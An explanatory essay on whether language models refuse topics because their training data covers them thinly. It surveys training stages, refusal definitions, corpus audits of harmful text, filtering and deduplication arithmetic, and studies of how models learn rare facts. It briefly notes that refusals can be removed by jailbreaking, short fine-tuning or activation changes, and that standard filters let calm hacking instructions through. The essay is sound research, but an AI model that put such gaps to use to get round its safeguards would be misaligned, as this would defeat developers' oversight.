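# Training data on refused topics, and whether refusals come from its scarcity

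## How models are trained, what a refusal is, and the three claims at issue

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do most of what people ask, but they commonly refuse to help with weapons, breaking into other people's computers, or finding private details about individuals. One explanation, scarcity, is that the models saw little text on these subjects while learning to write, had little practice at such tasks afterwards, and refuse because they have nothing good to offer. The more familiar explanation is that developers train them to refuse. Models get the text and the practice at different stages of training, so this section describes those stages first.

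### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. The model works through the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text made up mostly of web pages, books, papers and code. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. In the plain version of this procedure, nothing marks a passage as useful or dangerous, so the model is trained to predict a page on picking locks in the same way as a page on cooking rice. Pretraining therefore gives models capabilities "essentially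 indiscriminately", as Rathi and Radford (2026) put it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with the finished models. The developers pretrain the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then train them on 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion after that to accustom them to long documents.

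The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as in an exam paper, because both are plausible continuations. Base models are now less distinct from assistants than they were, however. The Olmo developers deliberately mix instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stretch. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts refusals into the pretraining data. It turns web pages that a classifier scored as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant explains why it will not help. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied refusals in base models, and commenters objected that some of the models were hardly "base". Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe utterances out of its corpus, and Qwen2's had added instruction data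 and text from earlier Qwen models. A base model that refuses a request may do so because its training data contained assistants refusing.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, which keeps the next-token penalty but uses text made up of prompts paired with good responses. The second is preference training, in which each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and the model learns to make the chosen one more likely relative to the other. *Direct preference optimization*, a common method, does this without first training a separate model to score responses. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and something scores them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the variant with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule does the scoring, for instance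 by checking a sum.

The argument about practice depends partly on how the last step assigns credit. In the Olmo recipe, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response is scored by its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same would happen if the model declined the task all eight times and earned the same reward each time.

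The version of Olmo 3 that gives direct answers gets practice at declining during supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.15 million prompts for that stage, of which roughly 110,000, or 5 percent, come from three safety datasets. The reinforcement learning stage uses about 172,000 prompts in four domains (instruction-following, mathematics, coding and general chat), with no separate domain for safety.

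### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. A wrong or invented answer is not a refusal, even if it is useless. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy that draws on the linguistic study of how people convey meaning in context, separates explicit refusals, which decline the action outright ("I cannot fulfill this request"), from implicit ones, which the reader has to infer from a reply such as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it". A common and easy way to count refusals is to check whether a reply opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but this misses many implicit refusals and doesn't show why the model declined.

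Researchers distinguish two kinds of refusal by their reason. A safety-based refusal responds to a request that the model's training treats as harmful or forbidden. A knowledge-based refusal responds to a question the model does not know the answer to. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of prompts that differ in little besides the kind of refusal they call for. One template is "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target is a person who does not exist, a good reply says there is no number to find. If the target is a real private individual, the reason to refuse is privacy. If the target is a public library, the model should just answer.

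Terminology varies between authors. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, use "abstention" for both kinds. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, use it only when the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for example because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. By their definition, a model gives a safety refusal "even when it is capable of complying". The title of *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes much the same distinction.

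The scarcity explanation bears on that phrase about capability. If the explanation is right, many refusals that look like "should not" are really cases of "cannot". The wording of a reply will not show which it is, since "I can't help with that" fits both a prohibition and an inability. Kissane and colleagues use the term "incompetent refusal" for a reply that turns down a request on the grounds that the model does not understand it or is not able to do it. That reason may be true, or it may only be a phrase that the model has learned.

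Ignorance and refusal can also occur separately. *Deep Ignorance*, a project on removing dangerous text from training data by the open-source research group EleutherAI, starts from the intuition that a model that knows nothing about bomb-making would be little help to a bomb-maker, even if it never refused a question on the subject. Lim and colleagues' definition of safety refusal allows for the reverse case, a model that knows the subject well but refuses to answer.

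### Three claims that are easy to run together

The scarcity explanation contains three propositions, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

The *knowledge claim* is that pretraining corpora contain too little text on refused topics for models to learn them. A topic can make up a small share of a corpus and still be covered by a lot of text. For example, 0.01% of 5.9 trillion tokens is 590 million tokens, or about 5,900 books of 100,000 tokens each. Establishing the claim therefore requires some account of how much text is enough, as well as evidence that the share is small. Models also don't need documents that match a request exactly, as Jeff Wu pointed out in an essay on training anti-racist models, *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). If developers removed every racist document from a corpus, a user could still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and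 the model's performance would depend on what it could carry over from other essays and from statements that resemble the thesis.

The *practice claim* is that post-training gives models little or no training signal on the tasks they refuse. Training signal here means examples to imitate, or rewards, that push a model towards doing the task well. A thousand examples of declining to write malware don't count, because they train the model not to do the task. The claim could be true even of a model that read a great deal about malware in pretraining. But tasks overlap, so a model with no practice at a refused task has usually had some relevant practice. For example, a model that has practised debugging ordinary programs has practised much of what writing malware requires.

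The *causal claim* is that models refuse because coverage of the topic is thin. (Coverage is the amount of text a corpus holds on a topic, in tokens, distinct documents and repetitions.) This claim does not follow from the other two. A developer who considers lock-picking dangerous might remove most pages about it from the corpus, leave it out of the model's practice tasks, and add several thousand examples of an assistant declining to discuss it. The same corpus might happen to hold equally little on repairing antique water clocks, a topic the developer never considered. The model then declines questions about locks but gives confident, bad advice about clocks. For lock-picking, the knowledge claim and the practice claim are both true, but the causal claim is false because the refusals come from the examples of declining. Thin coverage and refusal occur together only because the developer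 thought the subject was dangerous, which led her to both remove the pages and add the examples.

The model's lack of practice might even result from the refusals, because a developer who has decided that a model should decline some task has no reason to collect demonstrations of that task done well.

The causal claim is also missing a step between scarce text and refusal. Scarce text makes a model worse at predicting what comes next, and one would expect this to produce bad answers, often fluent ones. Next-token prediction by itself gives no obvious reason for the model to produce "I can't help with that" instead. Training for knowledge-based refusal could provide the missing step, since it teaches models to admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer. The most plausible version of the causal claim is probably that this habit spreads from obscure facts to forbidden subjects, so that refusals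 which look safety-based are actually knowledge-based. A milder version is that scarcity makes refusals more frequent without being their only source.

### What should be true if scarcity causes refusal

Four predictions follow from the causal claim, and they are not equally demanding.

If scarcity causes refusals, refused topics should be rarer in the corpus than answered ones. This prediction is the easiest to check, but confirming it would establish the least, because the lock-picking developer's corpus would satisfy it. Finding it false would be more useful, since scarcity does not explain the difference if models decline subjects that are as well covered as the ones they discuss freely.

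If scarce training data causes refusals, models should also refuse questions about rare but harmless topics, such as the rules of a small town's chess club, which no safety training forbids. A model that replies that it has no information about the club has given a knowledge-based refusal, and nobody disputes that thin coverage can produce those. Such refusals are not enough to support the causal claim, which also requires models to refuse harmless topics about as often as forbidden topics that are equally rare.

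Adding text on a topic to the corpus should weaken refusal, and removing it should strengthen refusal. Of the four, this comes closest to a direct test of cause, provided that everything else, especially post-training, stays fixed. The type of text also matters, because dialogues in which an assistant declines, like those of Maini and colleagues, would both cover the topic and teach the model to refuse it.

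Finally, if scarcity causes refusals, a model that stops refusing should turn out not to know the subject. Its answers should be empty or wrong, and it should score near 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test. To stop the refusals, a user can reword the request, which is called jailbreaking; a developer can fine-tune the model briefly to comply; and a researcher can alter its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. Correct answers would mean that the model already had the knowledge, unless the fine-tuning supplied it, which is a reason to keep the fine-tuning short. Wrong answers would support the knowledge claim but leave the causal claim open, since the model might have refused even if it had known the subject. A quiz is also a poor check on the practice claim, because a model can know the facts and still do badly at a long task it has never practised.

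### The opposite expectation

Thin coverage of a topic could plausibly make refusal weaker, because a model has to recognise a request as one it should decline, and recognition takes some acquaintance with the subject. Rathi and Radford raise the concern that a model might need to "know" the undesired material in order to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. They trace the idea to Wu's essay, which treats pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". Wu preferred to keep the objectionable text in the corpus and then teach the model what to do about it. In what he called "a very imperfect analogy", he compared this to a parent who wants an anti-racist child and so explains racism and how to oppose it, rather than hiding its existence. He also expected the balance to shift further towards fine-tuning over time, because better models would infer from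 context what a filter had removed.

On this view, a model with gaps in its training data would fail to refuse requests that it should, because it would not recognize their purpose. It might also refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, because it lacked the knowledge to tell them apart. The third prediction is then reversed, and more text on a topic would make correct refusals easier to teach.

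A model may need only a little text on a subject to recognize a request about it, just as a librarian can send a question about organic chemistry to the right shelf without being able to answer it. The effect of adding more text would then depend on how much the model had already seen. The first few documents on a subject would help the model refuse, while the next million might not affect refusal, though they would add a lot to what the model knew.

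## How much text on refused topics corpora contain, and what filtering and deduplication remove

The knowledge claim can be true only if corpora contain little text on refused topics, and several research groups have tried to measure how much there is. Most have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or two cleaned versions of it, C4 (an older English corpus) and FineWeb (a much larger one from 2024). Their results differ, by about a factor of ten for hate speech. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups count different things as "harmful".

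### Four things called harmful

A page can deal with a sensitive subject, use abusive language, have a harmful purpose, or contain operational detail, meaning instructions that a reader could follow. Some pages do all four, but many do only some of them. An encyclopedia article on nerve gas deals with a sensitive subject without abusive language, a harmful purpose, or operational detail. A football fan who swears at a referee uses abusive language about a subject that no chatbot refuses to discuss. A leaflet recruiting for a violent movement has a harmful purpose but may contain no instructions. A chemistry paper may give a usable procedure without abusive language or a harmful purpose.

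The claim that refusals come from a lack of knowledge is mainly about subjects and operational detail, because the requests models refuse are often for instructions. Abusive language is much easier to count, since a word list is enough.

Some measures mix all four. *Safety Pretraining* scores texts from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and a text can score 5 for hate speech, for instructions for an illegal act, or for publishing someone's private details. It also counts harmful phrases in a corpus. Its self-harm list includes "suicide hotline" and its weapons list includes "chemical warfare", so pages that urge readers to call a hotline and pages about chemical warfare in the First World War both raise the count.

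### What the audits found

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb in five categories of harm. They called a page "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report on a riot does, and "toxic" if it promotes or spreads the harm. The table gives shares of pages, and one page can fall into several categories.

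| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological (such as misinformation) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Sexual pages make up about half of the toxic text in Common Crawl. FineWeb's share of sexual pages is less than half as large, but its share of the other toxic categories is slightly larger, and its share of topical pages is three times as high. Mendu and colleagues attribute the rise in topical pages to quality filters, which remove many of Common Crawl's shopping pages and leave proportionally more news, health and law. Removing shopping pages probably also raises the share of the other toxic categories. Cleaning a corpus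 can therefore increase the share of text on sensitive subjects, even when developers have tried to remove some of it.

These labels contain errors. Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87 percent of GPT-4o's toxic labels, and it found 79 percent of the pages they judged toxic. It did worse on some categories. Only 59 percent of its self-harm labels were right, so the 1.6 percent for FineWeb may well be too high, though the test had just 12 toxic pages in that category.

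Older figures for hate speech are far higher. In 2021, Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano found it on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, and sexually explicit text on about 2 percent, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). Luccioni and Viviano sampled only 1 percent of the archive's files because they lacked the hardware for more. Mendu and colleagues describe the pair's method as keyword heuristics, which would count a page that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. GPT-4o also missed about four in ten of the hateful pages that the experts had identified, but that is far too few to explain the tenfold gap between the older and newer figures. The two studies agree quite well on sexual text, where vocabulary is a better guide to the kind of page it is.

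Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, searched an actual training set instead of a sample. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open family of models from Switzerland. The three most common English entries from a list of obscene words were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", with about 252 million hits combined. Hits from another list, of slurs and other "weaponized" words, included the French, German and Italian words for dying and killing. Hits like these include sex education, court reporting and obituaries, so they mostly measure the amount of text on sensitive subjects, which is large.

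Operational detail on weapons is much harder to find in these numbers. Mendu and colleagues have no category for it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues come closest, with 17 chemical terms taken from a book on chemical warfare agents. The most common by far were substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, and the researchers note that most mentions would occur outside instructions for making weapons. They also found rarer names with a clear link to chemical weapons, often in languages other than English, but a text can name a chemical without explaining how to make it.

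The filter audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much text about weapons gets through filters. It tested three classifiers, including Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, on 257,210 web sentences that four common filters had let through. None of the classifiers marked more than 10,800 sentences as unsafe, and Llama Guard put 6.7 percent of its unsafe verdicts under indiscriminate weapons, which makes at most about 720 sentences, or 0.3 percent of the sample. The share of usable instructions must be far smaller, since the label also covers text that only discusses weapons. The sample is also not typical of the web, because every sentence came from a document in which another sentence had triggered a filter.

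Operational detail on weapons is therefore probably rare, but this is an inference from counts of other things. Labels based on a text's purpose would also miss journal papers written in good faith, which are an important source of such detail.

### Rare compared with what

Even 0.01 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, and some refused topics have a much larger share. Mendu and colleagues put hacking at 33 percent of the toxic pages on illegal activities across their three corpora, which works out to about 0.3 percent of the pages in FineWeb. If those pages are of average length, 5 trillion tokens of similar web text would include about 15 billion tokens of them. This estimate excludes ordinary tutorials on network security, which count as topical or safe.

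Mathematics, which models handle well, also makes up a small share of web text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting 111 trillion tokens of English web text by subject, of which 0.86 trillion, or 0.8 percent, were mathematics. That is about the same as the share of Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues labelled toxic for illegal activities, and well below the share they labelled toxic for sexual content. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts tokens and the other counts pages, and because Reflection makes up for some of the shortage by training its model on scientific and technical text about twice. Still, it suggests that a topic's small share of web text is not enough to explain why models refuse it.

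If refusals came from scarce training data, refused topics should be rarer in corpora than answered ones. That looks false for sexual content and for crime in general. It may be true for instructions on building weapons, although plenty of harmless subjects must be just as rare.

### How a filter decides

Developers often begin by dropping every page from a list of sites, such as known pornography sites. This takes very little compute because the filter doesn't process the text, but it misses harmful posts on general forums and removes harmless pages on listed sites.

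Word lists filter individual pages. C4's makers used the public list of obscene words mentioned above, which has 403 English entries, and removed every page containing any of them. EleutherAI applied a more lenient rule in its *Deep Ignorance* project, which targets biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flags any document containing at least two of those terms. It flagged 8.42 percent of documents in the main pretraining corpus. Most of these cannot have been dangerous, since "pathogen" is one of the terms. But the figure gives an idea of how much biology related to the hazardous material the corpus contains, and a model trained on all of it has a lot of related information to reason from.

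A classifier can take context into account. It is usually a small model trained on labelled examples to give each text a score, such as the probability that it is unsafe. EleutherAI trained one on 198,184 documents and applied it only to text the word list had flagged, which kept filtering below 1 percent of the computation used to train the model itself. In the 50 billion tokens of the final training phase, the word list alone would have removed 9.36 percent of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 percent, so nearly half of the flagged documents were kept.

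A developer then has to choose a threshold, the score at which to remove a text. *Safety Pretraining* shows how much this choice matters. Its test set has 3,001 texts from an educational selection of FineWeb, which GPT-4o-mini had scored for harm, giving 2,548 of them a 0 and only 71 a 4 or a 5. The project's own filter takes the higher score from two classifiers. Removing every text that this filter scores 1 or above catches about 95 percent of the 453 texts with some degree of harm, but it also removes 671 of the 2,548 clean ones, more than a quarter. Removing only texts that the filter scores 4 or above catches 67 of the 71 worst texts, but it also removes 71 clean ones and 131 that GPT-4o-mini had rated between 1 and 3. At this higher threshold, three out of four removed texts are ones that the developer meant to keep.

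Simpler tools find much less. On the same test set, a profanity checker caught 9 percent of the texts scored 3 or above, and Llama Guard caught 26 percent.

### Why rare text is hard to filter

Most of the trouble comes from the base rate, the share of documents that are harmful before filtering. In a corpus of a billion documents with a base rate of 0.1 percent, one million are harmful. A very good classifier might catch 95 percent of those and wrongly flag only 1 percent of the harmless documents.

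The classifier removes 950,000 of the 1 million harmful documents. It also removes 1 percent of the 999 million harmless documents, which is about 10 million. Fewer than 9 percent of the roughly 10.9 million documents it removes are therefore harmful. Harmless documents are about a thousand times more numerous, so even a small error rate on them produces far more mistakes than there are harmful documents.

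The 50,000 harmful documents that remain are 0.005 percent of the corpus. At 1,000 tokens each, they amount to 50 million tokens, and the filter's success rate doesn't show whether a model can learn a subject from that much text. The 10 million wrongly removed documents will mostly be texts that resemble the harmful ones, such as toxicology papers and security manuals, so a filter for one subject also removes text on related subjects.

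The same problem affects audits. Up to a third of the pages in the experts' test set for GPT-4o were toxic. Harm is much rarer on ordinary web pages, so a larger share of the harmful labels there are probably false alarms, and the figures in the table may be somewhat too high.

Developers can raise the base rate of dangerous documents among those a classifier sees by first filtering for biological terms, as EleutherAI does. Documents without those terms never reach the classifier, so it can't flag them by mistake. However, a document that describes something dangerous in unusual words also skips the classifier and stays in the corpus, however good the classifier is.

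### What filters wrongly drop and keep

Word lists have long removed harmless text. According to Stranisci and colleagues, a 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that such lists suppress non-pornographic text by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts.

Stranisci and colleagues found similar errors in an audit published in June 2026. They tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl: a list of slurs, the C4 list of sexual words, the toxicity classifier from the open corpus Dolma, and a classifier trained on banned Reddit communities. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list accounted for 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence describing how a doctor examines a wart,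 while all four filters passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences, and they would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate of filters in general. The students were also judging whether removing a sentence would do more harm than keeping it, and they didn't always agree. Still, the direction of the result fits the base-rate arithmetic.

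Language models used as filters make stranger mistakes. *Safety Pretraining* tried several small ones during development. A Llama model gave a score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation, to an article about motorized sunglasses in which the writer joked that a "massive glowing ball" outside was sending radiation at everyone. A small Qwen model flagged a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity".

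The four filters in the audit look for slurs, insults and sexual vocabulary, and none has a category for weapons, hacking or private information. Calm, well-written instructions for breaking into a computer would pass all four. The subjects these filters reduce are therefore a poor match for the subjects models refuse. If refusals came from filtered data, a model trained on data cleaned this way should be more reluctant to discuss sex than to write malware. There is little reason to expect this pattern, and developers who want a model to decline both will give it examples of doing so.

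### What developers say they remove

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report that Apertus's developers ran toxicity classifiers in nine languages and did not filter text for toxicity in languages with little data. The developers also removed copyrighted material and all pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, and replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. At least in this model, the replacements give some direct support to the claim that models refuse requests for private contact details because they lack the knowledge. Apertus cannot recite an email address that was deleted before training, though its training data may still contain a good deal about the person.

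Reflection works on a larger scale, starting with 245 billion web pages, and describes its filtering almost entirely in terms of quality. After it removes duplicates, heuristic filters based on features such as document length and word length discard 63 percent of the remaining tokens, not counting text in other languages. Quality classifiers then discard half of what is left. The company tested its quality judgments partly on well-written pages about taboo subjects, presumably to check that the classifier would not rate a page as badly written because its subject was unpleasant.

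Quality filters can unintentionally remove much of the text on a subject. Reflection tested a widely used set of heuristic filters, at their usual settings, on the technical web pages it had selected for its final corpus. The filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion in all. Pages full of formulas and code don't look like normal prose, and a page explaining a software vulnerability wouldn't either. A developer using the standard filters might therefore end up with equally little text on hacking and tensor algebra, though only hacking is likely to become a refused topic.

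### How deduplication finds copies

The web contains a huge number of duplicate pages, and removing them changes a corpus more than any filter for harm does. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step alone reduced Reflection's 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

Changing a single word changes a document's fingerprint, so developers then look for near-copies, usually with MinHash. MinHash first lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two. Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long, so MinHash estimates *s* from a few numbers per document.

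To get one such number, the method uses a hash function to turn every run in a document into a random-looking value, and keeps the smallest. The smallest value across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their runs. The two documents have the same minimum if they share that run, and different minimums otherwise. The chance of a match is therefore exactly *s*.

One match could be luck, so the method repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into *b* buckets of *r* values each. Two documents count as near-copies if all *r* values agree in at least one bucket. The chance that a given bucket agrees is *s*ʳ, and the chance that at least one does is

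1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

FineWeb and its multilingual successor, *FineWeb2* (2025), both use 14 buckets of 8 values. For a pair of documents with similarity *s* = 0.75, any one bucket matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The probability that none of the 14 match is 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the method has a 0.77 chance of treating the pair as near-copies. It is almost certain to do so at a similarity of 0.9, but the chance is only about 5 percent at 0.5.

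Because this curve is steep, deduplication removes copies of a text but leaves retellings. If someone reposts a set of instructions with a new introduction, deduplication will probably remove the repost. But if ten people explain the same procedure in their own words, their explanations share few five-word runs, and all ten stay. Deduplication can therefore remove most of the repetition on a topic while leaving nearly all the distinct documents.

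Deduplication is also less thorough in practice than the formula suggests, because developers often split a corpus into parts and look for copies only within each part. *DataComp-LM* (2024) examined a reproduction of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, that had been deduplicated in 16 parts, and found that searching the whole corpus would have removed another 45 percent of its documents. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) similarly distinguishes between removing copies within each source, such as web pages or books, and removing them across all sources. Only the second method finds the duplicate when a manual appears both on a website and in a collection of books.

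### What deduplication does to rare text

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains one set of instructions 500 times and another once, and deduplication removes half of the corpus. That share is realistic, since Reflection's search for near-copies removed 52.6 percent of its tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Copies of the popular text | 500 | 1 |
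| Share of the popular text | 0.05% | 0.0002% |
| Copies of the rare text | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the rare text | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

The popular text's share of the corpus falls by a factor of 250, and the rare text's share doubles. If the developer has fixed the amount of training at a million documents, the model now has to go through the smaller corpus twice. It is trained on the popular text twice instead of 500 times, and on the rare text twice instead of once.

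Developers often train on the same data more than once. Reflection trained its model on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, using each token 1.7 times on average. *FineWeb2* removes duplicates and then deliberately repeats documents based on how many copies there were originally, and part of the Apertus training data contains up to eight copies of abundant, high-quality documents. As a result, the number of times a text is used in training may have little to do with how often it appeared on the web.

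The effect of deduplication on refused topics depends on the kind of text written about them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes MinHash as especially good at finding templated pages, such as licences and the filler text that websites use to attract search engines. Advertising for pornography is probably often of this kind. Deduplication would also reduce a manual reposted on hundreds of sites to a copy or two, while an obscure forum thread containing a working procedure would make up a larger share of the remaining text.

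The order of filtering and deduplication could also matter. If 500 near-copies of a manual go through a filter that misses 5 percent, about 25 may get through, provided that the surrounding pages differ enough to change the filter's scores. Deduplication then reduces the 25 to one, which stays in the corpus. If deduplication comes first, the filter gets a single copy and has a 95 percent chance of removing it. The RefinedWeb pipeline filtered first. The FineWeb2 and Beam pipelines removed near-copies before most of their filtering, apparently for reasons unrelated to harm.

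Removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse for training. Common Crawl consists of many separate snapshots of the web, and the same page can appear unchanged in dozens of them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb's developers removed near-copies within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, and then tried removing copies across snapshots too. Keeping one document per web address removed 71.5 percent of those tokens, and three ways of removing repeated lines removed between 78 and 85 percent. Models trained on each of these smaller corpora did consistently worse than models trained on the 20 trillion tokens, so the developers kept the copies across snapshots.

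The arithmetic above suggests one reason. A page that stays online for years and appears in many snapshots is often a good one, while spam tends to disappear sooner. Removing copies across snapshots therefore reduces the share of long-lived pages and increases the share of pages that appeared only once. FineWeb keeps those copies, so it also contains repeated copies of any long-lived page on a refused topic.

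Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how deduplication affects harmful text. Developers judge deduplication by how many tokens it removes and how well the resulting models do on general tests. Comparing Common Crawl with FineWeb in the audit by Mendu and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication, because FineWeb was also filtered. A fairly simple direct test would be to score the same crawl for harm before and after removing copies, with no other change, and to count distinct documents as well as tokens.

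## How little text a model needs to learn a topic

Whether the knowledge claim is true depends on how much text a model needs to learn a topic. Some researchers have measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. Others have removed a topic from the training data, trained a new model on the rest, and checked what it fails to learn.

### Facts that appear in only a few documents

The best-known study of rare facts is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), though its models are now several generations old. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were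 around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

Ten documents is very little, and fewer still were useful. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of those documents contained enough information to answer the question. So for questions with ten matching documents, BLOOM got a quarter right from perhaps three documents that stated the fact, although it may have guessed some of the answers.

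Unlike the models, people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on the C4 web corpus, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. On questions that had had only a few, both models did about equally badly, because the first had learned little from those few documents. The drop in score after removing text therefore also measures how much the model had learned from it.

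Larger models did better. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters. But accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with size. The researchers extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, though the paper's introduction says 10¹⁵. Both figures far exceed the parameter count of any existing model.

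Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested newer models on a harder kind of fact. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the replies against databases of publications. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly literature, as a stand-in. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references, from 0 to 1, roughly follows

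quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A tenfold larger model adds 1.48 inside the brackets, and a tenfold larger literature adds 0.46. Because 1.48 is about 3.2 times 0.46, a tenfold larger model should do equally well on a topic with 10³·², or about 1,600, times fewer works. This is only a correlation, and it leaves 40 percent of the variation unexplained. Larger models may also have had better training data.

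The largest model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. The second score is surprisingly good for so few works, even if the model got some partial credit by drawing on general works about school dropout.

Scarce training data can explain refusals only if models refuse when they don't know a topic. Smith and colleagues report one refusal in 912 combinations of model and topic, when OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano declined to list references on biometric voter registration. Models that didn't know the literature mostly made up references. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, produced 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith for all 24 topics. However, the prompt asked for a list with no commentary,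 which discourages a model from admitting ignorance.

### Repetition, storage and competition

Counting documents is a crude way to measure how often a fact appears in training, since one document may repeat it and another may only mention it in passing. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by writing biographies of imaginary people, training models only on those, and counting exposures, meaning the number of times a fact appears in training in any wording. Their experiments also predate 2025 and used small models, but they are still a useful account of how much a model can store.

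"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" measured in bits how much its models had learned. A birth date picked at random from 67,200 possible dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, to record. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. Capacity grew in proportion to size, so a model with ten times the parameters could hold about ten times as many facts.

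At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Those texts total about 20.5 billion words, so they average less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. At that rate, a 100,000-word manual contains under 70,000 bits, about 1/200,000 of the model's capacity. A technical manual is probably denser than average, but lack of space can't be the reason a model fails to learn one.

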